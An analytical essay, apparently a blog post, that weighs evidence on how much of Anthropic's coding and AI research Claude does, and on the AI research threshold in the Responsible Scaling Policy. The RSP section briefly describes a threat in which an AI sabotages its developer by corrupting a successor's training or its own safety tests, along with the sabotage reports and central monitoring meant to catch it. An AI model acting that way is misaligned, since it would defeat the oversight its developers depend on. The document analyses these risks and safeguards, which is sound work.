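Greenblatt objected more to the claim that the early forecast had already come true than to the forecast itself. He concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand statements on such questions, especially since Amodei gains from appearing to be right and from AI appearing to move fast. He asked Anthropic to publish the number in a formal document and explain how it reached that number. The June essay largely did this. The S-1 was less clear than the essay, because "contributions" could mean many things.

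He also argued that 90% was less impressive than it sounded and would probably make engineers less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code. A commenter on his post objected that engineers at a good company are responsible for the code they merge, and said they would be surprised by a productivity gain below fourfold if that code was still good. But good code can still have little value. In the 2025 study, respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude, and their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation and small tools. Since they chose to do this work only once Claude made it easier, most of it was presumably worth less to them than the work they were already doing.

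### Eight times as much code, then 45 times

Anthropic also counts how much code each engineer merges. From 2021 to 2024, the number of lines per engineer per day stayed flat. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself instead of suggesting snippets to copy, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. (The essay's introduction gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which can't be quite right if output had already climbed during 2025.)

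Anthropic writes that the eightfold increase in lines of code is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity and not quality. It adds that it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, so they have no direct reason to pad their code. But Claude may write more lines than a person would for the same job, and when code is easy to produce, people are tempted to build things they would otherwise have skipped.

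Some of the work people had skipped was valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. It makes little sense to say Claude saved four years of work, because no company would have assigned someone to the task for that long.

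The eightfold figure is also a check on the 80% share. If Claude wrote about 80% of eight times the old volume, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Hardly anyone at Anthropic can be typing more code by hand than before Claude Code existed, so a large part of the remainder must be generated files or code by Claude that Anthropic failed to attribute to it. This supports the company's claim that its 80% figure is conservative.

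According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the S-1 gives a much larger increase, with the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 more than 45 times the 2024 level. If both documents count the same thing, output per engineer grew eightfold in a year and a half and then more than fivefold in a single quarter.

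The 45-fold jump could be partly real. Anthropic also disclosed that the value of its internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April, that value exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. Employees were also using models that no customer had. But a change in what counts as contributed code could produce the same jump, and so could a few engineers who each run hundreds of agents and pull up the average. The figure is therefore good evidence that the amount of code grew enormously, but weak evidence of how much more Anthropic's engineers got done.

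Another study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), gives some support for a real gain. It followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they took up new AI tools, so the rise can't be explained by Anthropic hiring more productive people. However, employees may have taken up the tools because they had more to do. The team, which included two of Anthropic's economists and two outside researchers, used internal data and 17 interviews. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that code commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer were about five times what they had been six months earlier. It also relays the researchers' caution that more code isn't necessarily better code.

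### Whether the code is any good

Anthropic separates two requirements for good code: it has to work, and another engineer has to be able to understand and build on it.

Anthropic measures the success rate of Claude Code sessions, which it sorts into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended tasks. In an open-ended task, the problem has no clear specification and the engineer doesn't know what the answer looks like. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success if Claude Code clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The success rate on open-ended tasks was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

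A rise that large is probably at least partly real, but the measure has weaknesses. A model judging work by another model in its family may miss the same mistakes. Judging a session also misses bugs that surface weeks later. And because the measure depends on people noticing mistakes, the success rate will go up if engineers come to trust Claude and read its code less carefully, even if the code is no better. Anthropic warns only that changes in the mix of work can move the numbers in the short term.

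The only evidence on readability is staff opinion. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by June 2026, though Anthropic acknowledges that they don't all agree. Anthropic expected Claude's code to be better within the year. A highlighted line in the same essay states the judgement without the qualifier "many believe". People usually notice poor readability only when they have to change the code later, so opinions formed within a few months are weak evidence either way.

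Claude also automatically reviews every proposed code change for bugs, security flaws and other defects before anyone merges it. Anthropic examined past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, and estimated that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them before they reached users.

That result is useful because skilled engineers had missed every one of those bugs. But it can't show that Claude reviews code better than people do, because the sample leaves out the bugs that people caught, which never caused an incident. An automated reviewer used alone might miss many of the bugs that people catch. It would also need a low rate of false alarms, since engineers soon learn to ignore a tool that keeps warning them about nothing. And the reviewer now mostly reads code written by Claude, so it may be prone to the same mistakes as the author.

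### People as the bottleneck

Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as the volume of code grew. If an engineer spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024, reviewing eight times as much at the same speed would take eight hours a day. At 45 times the volume, people can't be reading most of the code line by line, so they have to rely on automated tests, Claude's own review and spot checks.

Wilmers and colleagues found the same constraint across the company. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed interactively logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. One engineer told the researchers about "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent around 80% of their session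 time waiting for a person to respond. If the six hours include this waiting, the agents were active for about 1.2 hours per employee hour.

Employees responded by building tools to keep track of their agents. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, so employees spend some of the time Claude saves them on writing code managing it instead.

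Amodei said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that some of his engineers had stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. Fortune (2026) reports that he added that the model might be doing "most, maybe all of what software engineers do end-to-end" in six to twelve months. He began that sentence with "I think… I don't know", according to Free Press Journal's *'We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do'*.

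That is a much bigger claim than writing 90% of the code, because it includes the design and security decisions that he had left to programmers in March 2025. The twelve months end in January 2027. One could argue for "most" by counting the hours the work would once have taken. "All" looks very unlikely while agents spend most of their time waiting for instructions and Anthropic still describes its engineers as directing and reviewing the work. In October 2025, Greenblatt's median date for the full automation of research engineering at the leading AI company was around the start of 2032, though he considered a date before 2029 plausible. Progress in 2026 was faster than he expected, so his median date may be too late.

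## How much of AI research Claude does

By mid-2026 Anthropic's engineers were each merging about eight times as much code as in 2024, but that doesn't mean they were getting eight times as much research done. A researcher also thinks up experiments, waits for training runs to finish, works out what the results mean and argues about them with colleagues. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much faster coding helps her. Suppose coding took half of her time before AI, and AI makes her eight times faster at it. Her work as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

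1 / ((1 − 0.5) + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

Even if AI wrote all her code instantly, she would only be twice as fast.

This calculation holds only if she writes as much code per project as before. In that case she would finish 1.8 times as many projects and merge 1.8 times as much code. But Anthropic's eightfold figure counts merged lines, so its staff must be writing far more code per project. How much more research they do depends on what the additional code is worth.

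### Kwa's estimate

Thomas Kwa of METR argued in a July 2026 note that the additional code is probably worth quite a lot. Researchers choose how to spend their time, he reasoned, so if more code did nothing for their research, they would spend the hours AI saves them on something else, and the volume of code would not have risen eightfold.

To turn this into a number, Kwa uses a production function, an economist's formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. The simplest one, called Cobb-Douglas, is

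research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If other work stays the same and the amount of code grows by a factor of M, research output grows by a factor of M^β. Kwa sets β at one half, so the eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

The result is higher than 1.8 because the formula allows code to replace some of the other work. A researcher might, for example, run thirty versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which three to run. Kwa also tried a more general formula, in which a number σ sets how easily code can replace other work. When σ is zero, code can't replace any of it, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law.

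| σ | Coding speed needed to produce eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible, since code output can at most double | – | – |
| 0.5 | 23 times the old speed | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes from row to row. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding. AI must then have made coding enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much code, and they have plenty of time left for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers code nearly all day, and a modest gain in speed is enough. The stability is partly luck, because the uplift varies least when code output has grown about 7.4-fold, which is close to eight.

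The estimate is much more sensitive to β. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is quite uncertain about it. If researchers spent less than a third of their time coding before AI, the Cobb-Douglas uplift falls below two, the cube root of eight. Anthropic's figure also covers everyone who merges code, including people who build products. If the product builders' output grew faster than the researchers' did, the gain to research is smaller.

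Kwa raises several objections to his own estimate. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than the code that matters most, and when he models this, the uplift drops to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines of code to do the same thing. In a METR experiment in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about two.

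Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its earlier level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in spring 2026. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this period, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones. But Kwa concedes that people who no longer have time to read their code may let it bloat.

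Code that is barely useful is the more serious problem. Kwa's colleagues at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project. People may also write more code simply because it has become fun. Either habit undermines the assumption that researchers spend their time where it helps research most. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as a person's, and half of it is nearly worthless, the eightfold increase shrinks to 2.7-fold and the uplift is 1.6.

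Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. His own central estimate is about 2.5, and he points out that he assumed AI helps only with code. If it also made the rest of the job 1.3 times faster, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. An uplift above two looks likely, but the line count can't establish that without better evidence about what the lines are for.

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa thinks both claims can be true, because progress also depends on chips. He borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

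pace of AI R&D = researcher uplift^0.55 × growth in computing power^0.45

With computing power held constant, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.8, and they would have to become 3.5 times as productive for the pace to double. Kwa doesn't find this reassuring, because computing power isn't constant. If it grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, progress would be about five times as fast, though AI's help would account for only a doubling.

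### Tests of research skill

Anthropic also tests the research ability of every Claude model it releases. It gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

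A program that took 100 minutes would take 25 after the human's work and about two after Claude's. Nobody has reported how far a person would get in a week, so these figures don't show that Claude is 13 times as good as the researcher. The speedup also depends on how inefficient the original program was. Anthropic warns that one would not see the same speedup in real training, where engineers have already removed most of the easy waste.

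The comparison between models is more useful, because each model faced the same task. In eleven months, Claude went from doing slightly worse than a researcher would in an afternoon to doing far better. Still, this is about the most favourable kind of research problem for an AI agent, because someone else has set the goal, a clock measures success within minutes, and almost nothing is lost when an attempt fails. CORE-Bench, a public test in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data, also has a known answer. AI systems scored about 20% on it in 2024 and reached roughly the highest achievable score fifteen months later.

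Anthropic also tried to test judgement. It searched Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a model had done badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

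Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. Each figure is based on 129 moments and could be off by about eight percentage points by chance, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so a model could often win by proposing almost anything else. The 64% figure therefore doesn't show that a model has better judgement than a researcher. To check the judge, Anthropic also ran the test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won about 20% of the time.

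Together, the two results suggest that Claude was still behind researchers overall. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time where researchers had gone astray and 20% of the time at their strong moments. If every decision resembled one of these two groups and the win rates held, researchers would have to go astray in more than two thirds of their decisions for the model to match them, and they surely do better than that. The low score on strong moments also makes it less likely that the judge simply prefers Claude's suggestions, though it could still favor them slightly.

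### What researchers report, and how far to believe them

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview made researchers about four times as productive on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic called this plausible but thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have considered the subtleties of the question.

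METR's experiments give a stronger reason for doubt. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

That result can't be applied directly to Anthropic in 2026, because the tools have improved greatly and some of the developers' trouble came from inexperience with them. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) tried to update the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original group finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones in about 4% less. Both estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect.

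METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low, because the people who gain most from AI no longer want to work without it. Some developers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Survey results depend heavily on the questions asked. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but creating 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

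The two can differ because people take on new work when AI makes it easy. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Counted by time saved, this week's speed is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

The academic appears almost four times as productive, even if the website hardly matters. Anthropic tried to word its question to exclude this kind of work, but METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys count it anyway.

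Answers about value may also be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 experiment, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public output from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. The sample also isn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

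If the gap between speed and value is the same at Anthropic as in METR's survey, a fourfold gain in speed would mean 1.9 to 2.7 times as much value. This correction is crude, and it is too large if Anthropic's researchers answered the question as written. But the result is close to Kwa's range, which he derived from different data, and not far above Greenblatt's 1.6. Together, these estimates seem to support an uplift of between 1.5 and 3 times in spring 2026.

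METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers about their teams instead of asking people about themselves. In its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR also criticised the staff survey for its coarse answer options and the framing of its questions.

### The R&D Automation Index

In January 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote in *When AI Builds AI* that the public evidence on automated AI research was insufficient and came almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. On 17 September, Anthropic voluntarily published more systematic evidence in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It includes the R&D Automation Index, a prototype that tracks how much of Anthropic's AI R&D Claude performs.

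The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI is a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, and O*NET is a database of the tasks that make up American jobs. Epoch drew up a similar list of more than sixty tasks for AI research, such as watching a training run for problems, and rated how far AI had automated each. Anthropic applied the scale to its own work.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
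|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | Levels 0 to 2 together: under 10% |
| 1, marginal | Occasional help with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text | |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | At least 64% |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
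| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the share at level 4 below 1% in February, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts it at 1% in March. So almost all of the rise took place in about five months.

"Leads" is easy to misread. Bloomberg's Shirin Ghaffary described that work as "driven by" Claude in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, but at level 4 a person still decides what to ask for, steps in when the work goes wrong and approves the result. However, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, so people can't have followed most of them closely.

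Anthropic built the index by having Claude rate the company's internal work from Slack messages, documents and other records. These records vary in how fully they describe the work. Someone may post that Claude found and fixed a problem without mentioning that a researcher spent the morning narrowing it down. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across companies. If the same Claude model rated every month's work in the same way, a bias in Claude's favour would distort the level of the index more than its growth. Someone outside the company should still rate a sample of the same records.

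Epoch describes its ratings as "quite subjective", and they can change depending on how one divides work into tasks. For example, a person might pick the question for an experiment while Claude writes the code and runs it. This might count as collaboration if rated as a single task, but if it is split into three, the person does one task and Claude leads the other two. Epoch recommends splitting tasks whenever AI might automate the parts at very different times, which makes the ratings more informative but still leaves a lot of choice in how to divide the work.

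The index can also rise more abruptly than Claude's abilities improve. If Claude was already doing most of the work on many tasks in February, but needed slightly too much direction to count as leading, a small improvement could have moved all of them to level 4 at once. The same could happen with the large amount of work now at level 3.

The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up research. If the tasks Claude leads took no human time and everything else went at the old pace, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of only 1.35x. The real speedup is higher because Claude also accelerates the work it collaborates on, but the index doesn't measure by how much. METR had far more internal evidence for its November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

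The index is still Anthropic's best measure for tracking automation over time, because it covers research as a whole and not just code. Its clearest result may be that the bottom row of the table is empty. The index would be more useful if other companies also published one.

### Choosing what to work on

Mint explains that to reach level 5, an AI system would have to identify a problem, work out what needed to be done, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human involvement. Claude is weakest at the early steps. In June Anthropic wrote that people were still better at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end. One employee said that "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement, test and evaluate them". In the April experiment, agents designed all of their own alignment experiments, but people had picked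 the problem and written the scoring rules.

A sceptic can argue that these remaining human tasks matter most, and that if Claude can't do them, it is only a capable assistant. Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that. So even if Claude never develops good judgement, each person could direct far more research than before.

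Anthropic supposes that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5%, and AI did everything else instantly, researchers would be 20 times as productive, by Amdahl's law. By Greenblatt's formula, that would speed up progress about fivefold with the same number of chips. This is a strong argument that AI can accelerate research substantially before it has taste.

But judgement also matters between the big ideas, because a company has to decide every week which experiments get its chips. Anthropic reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than it has the capacity to pursue. When agents can write code quickly but chips are scarce, a badly chosen experiment wastes the company's most expensive resource. Faster agents therefore make good choices more valuable, and people may need to spend more than 5% of their time on choosing experiments.

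Anthropic cites the next-step test as an early sign that Claude may learn this judgement. The test covers decisions whose consequences show up within the same session, but it can take months to find out whether a research problem was worth choosing. A model therefore has far fewer examples to learn from, and graders struggle more to tell good choices from lucky ones.

People also learn to choose problems after seeing only a few examples, and a model could practise on small experiments that finish within an hour. It is not known whether that skill would carry over to decisions about large training runs, and Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce this kind of judgement. In a better test, Claude and senior researchers would rank the same proposed experiments before all of them were run.

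## The AI research threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy

In the RSP, Anthropic sets a threshold for the automation of its research and specifies the consequences of meeting it. It has changed both the threshold and the consequences several times since 2023. On 10 November 2026, it announced that it had met the threshold, under a definition introduced four months earlier.

### How the rule works

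Anthropic built the policy on if-then commitments, which require the company to apply stricter safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a model that knows enough biology to help someone make a weapon. Such a model would need better protection against misuse and theft of its weights. The original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic described the second and third levels in detail and left the higher ones mostly undefined, expecting to understand them better by the time it needed them.

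The rule has three parts: a definition of the capability, an assessment of whether models have it, and the safeguards required if they do. The assessment is the hardest part. In 2023 Anthropic planned to run tests it had specified in advance. From October 2024 it instead had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early.

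A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post about the October 2024 version, thought this made the policy much weaker. The commenter said the 2023 version already let Anthropic "retroactively declare red lines green" by calling a test overly conservative, and the new one relied on the judgement of the company's leaders. That is a fair worry, but the new approach was strict in one respect, because doubt counted against a model if Anthropic had to show that it was safely below a threshold.

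The current wording seems to reverse this for AI research. Anthropic now treats the threshold as met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold, so the threshold is not met if Anthropic can't determine whether they do.

### The versions from 2023 to 2026

| Version and date | What Anthropic had to find | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A model can replicate and adapt on its own | Third-level safeguards |
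| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development | Stronger safeguards, possibly at the fourth level |
| 2.1, March 2025: AI R&D-4 | A model can fully automate entry-level AI research work | Third-level security and a written case about misalignment |
| 2.1, March 2025: AI R&D-5 | A model can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling" | Safeguards beyond the third level |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Company plans, outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports, and delay in some competitive situations |
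| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all research staff, or AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's contributions | As in 3.0 |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much | As in 3.0 |

The 2023 policy had no threshold for AI research. Its nearest equivalent was autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep going without human help. According to Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026), the benchmark was tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically require safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that models with these abilities wouldn't need third-level safeguards after all.

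The same version introduced the AI research threshold. Anthropic worried that AI could advance faster than the company could evaluate it, and saw automated AI research as an early warning that other kinds of research might be automated too. According to AI Productivity, a model that could do complex AI research on its own might need fourth-level protections or higher.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. AI R&D-4 covered the ability to do a junior researcher's work, and AI R&D-5 the ability to dramatically accelerate effective scaling, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in the algorithms that use it. A company could reach AI R&D-4 long before AI R&D-5, since automating junior research work does little to relieve shortages of chips or good senior judgement.

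In the changelog for version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic explains that its main worry at the AI R&D-4 threshold was an AI system sabotaging the company from within, rather than someone stealing the system's weights. A model that does much of the research can corrupt the training of its successor or the tests of its own safety. So crossing the threshold required an "affirmative case", a document that would identify the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had mitigated them.

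Anthropic (2025) wrote a trial version of such a document about Claude Opus 4, which it judged below the threshold. Anthropic's stress-testing team and METR both reviewed the document. From Opus 4.5 onwards, the company promised a sabotage report for every clearly more capable model, because it found it harder to rule out that a model had crossed AI R&D-4.

In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced both levels, including the one for automating junior researchers, with a single threshold close to AI R&D-5. Part of the junior-researcher level's function moved to a category called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities", which covers AI systems with enough access and skill to do lasting damage from inside an organisation. Anthropic promised to describe that danger in its Risk Reports, which it must publish whether or not its models have crossed the AI research threshold.

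Under the new definition, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic wrote in April that it meant the pace of progress. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling researchers' productivity makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast if computing power stays the same.

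### The current definition

Version 3.4 sets out two ways to cross the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. If those people cost $1 billion a year, for illustration, models that could replace them all for $5 billion would meet this condition, but models that could replace only 95% of them would not. According to the R&D Automation Index, Claude did none of Anthropic's AI R&D fully autonomously in August, so this condition was probably far from being met.

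The other route is "dramatic acceleration", and it has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
- That rate is also double the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such contributions.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to factors such as more staff or more computing power.
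- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In a footnote, Anthropic explains what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and better algorithms make it three times as effective. Together they give a ninefold increase. Double the rate means two such years in one, so the increase would have to be

9 × 9 = 81-fold

and not 18-fold. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold to reach 81. As 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, AI would have to fit three normal years of algorithmic progress into one. "Doubling" therefore sounds easier than it is, because AI can speed up research much more readily than the supply of chips.

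The example uses effective computing power, but the threshold itself refers to "aggregate capabilities" without specifying a measure, so Anthropic can choose an index that combines many benchmarks. On such an index, a model with exceptional research skills and ordinary skills elsewhere might look like a small improvement. The faster progress would then appear only later, in the models that model helped to build.

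### Which past counts as normal

Version 3.0 used progress in 2018–2024 as the baseline. Since April, the baseline has been progress without "significant AI contributions", and Anthropic has not specified dates for it. In July, the company added the comparison with the fastest progress sustained over at least three model generations, but did not define a generation.

This choice matters because progress sped up in 2025. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic was fairly confident in its August Risk Report that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up. Suppose progress ran at a pace of 1 until 2024 and 1.5 in 2025. If AI contributed little to the 2025 pace and that pace lasted for three generations, it becomes the fastest normal pace, and the threshold rises from 2 to 3. If AI was already contributing significantly, the 2025 pace is excluded and the threshold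 stays at 2.

Anthropic made the July change because of a different case, in which AI only keeps progress from slowing down. In version 3.1, Anthropic had compared the actual pace of progress only with the pace it would expect without AI's contributions. If ideas became so hard to find that progress would fall to half its old speed without AI, and AI restored it to the old speed, AI would have doubled the pace by that measure, even though progress was no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this shouldn't count, because the same forces might continue to cancel out and the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

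This makes sense for a rule about speed. But a company in that position would depend on AI for half of its progress, and its staff might find it hard to check the work. If the slowdown had a temporary cause, such as a shortage of chips, the pace could also jump as soon as the shortage ended. The RSP has a separate category for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which should cover the danger of dependence, but the company could still be unprepared for the sudden jump.

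### What "attributable" means

People can agree on how fast AI is improving and still disagree on whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. For example, according to the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez's summary of METR's November findings, METR estimated that the pace had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

If the old pace is set to 1 and treated as the normal pace the policy refers to, the new pace is 2. AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2, so the pace without AI would have been 1.2.

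On a loose reading, the threshold depends on AI's share of the increase in pace. The pace doubled, and AI was responsible for four fifths of the increase, which is surely "substantial". On this reading, Anthropic has crossed the threshold if the trend also seems likely to accelerate.

On a strict reading, AI must have doubled the pace by itself. It raised the pace from 1.2 to 2, a factor of

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.67

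which falls short. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.67 before AI had doubled it. That number is within METR's range, so even METR's own uncertainty spans both verdicts.

| Situation | Pace without AI | Actual pace | AI's share of the speed-up | AI's effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI prevents a slowdown | 0.5 | 1 | No speed-up | 2 times |
| More computing power does most of the work | 1.8 | 2 | 20% | 1.1 times |
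| METR's central estimates | 1.2 | 2 | 80% | 1.67 times |
| Same share, faster progress | 1.33 | 2.67 | 80% | 2 times |

The wording of version 3.4 supports both readings. Anthropic requires double the rate it would "expect" without AI's contributions. If that means the rate today's staff and chips would achieve without AI, the strict reading follows. The July change supports this reading, since AI that merely prevents a slowdown would be a problem only if Anthropic were making that comparison. But the separate condition about attribution would then be almost redundant, because the comparison would already have removed the effects of extra staff and computing power. That condition makes more sense if the expected rate is a continuation of the old trend.

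The loose reading seems slightly more natural to me as a matter of text, because Anthropic asks only that a substantial contribution be plausible.

Rodriguez relays an argument from the philosopher Toby Ord that the pace of progress has not doubled. Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for that jump. At that rate, Anthropic is not over the threshold on either reading.

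### Whether future models count

Since April, the threshold has also counted as crossed if Anthropic expects a doubling that it hasn't yet observed. Anthropic crossed it on this basis in November, citing future models and its overall rate of progress.

Counting expectations makes sense because a benchmark score reflects how fast research was going months earlier, when people built the model. A company that waits for the trend to appear in finished models will start its precautions after the acceleration has begun.

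But Anthropic set no limit on how far ahead it may look and no minimum probability. Read literally, the condition is almost too easy to meet, because in March 2025 the company publicly expected powerful AI within two years, and such AI would presumably do far more than double the pace of research. "Expect" must therefore refer to something nearer and more certain, and Anthropic decides how near and how certain. Outsiders can't easily check that decision. Zinner points out that Anthropic's redactions of METR's study covered its forecasts for future models.

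Relying on expectations also makes it unclear which model has crossed the threshold. Some of the policy's requirements apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross the threshold. If the company crosses it because of models it has yet to build, its current models may not qualify as highly capable.

### What the threshold triggers

Anthropic separates the safeguards it plans to pursue whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. For automated AI research, it plans "moonshot" security projects intended to protect models from the world's best-resourced attackers. It also wants "eyes on everything", meaning that it would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that departs from Claude's published constitution. It plans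 systematic alignment tests that include studying the model's internal workings. It wants its own testers to become better at breaking its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined.

Most of these plans come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". The policy introduces the plans with "We will", but a footnote explains that the list only summarises commitments from elsewhere. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, writes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals at this threshold. Anthropic may miss them without breaking the policy.

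| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Moonshot security projects, central logs, alignment tests, stronger internal testing | Goals that Anthropic commits to pursue |
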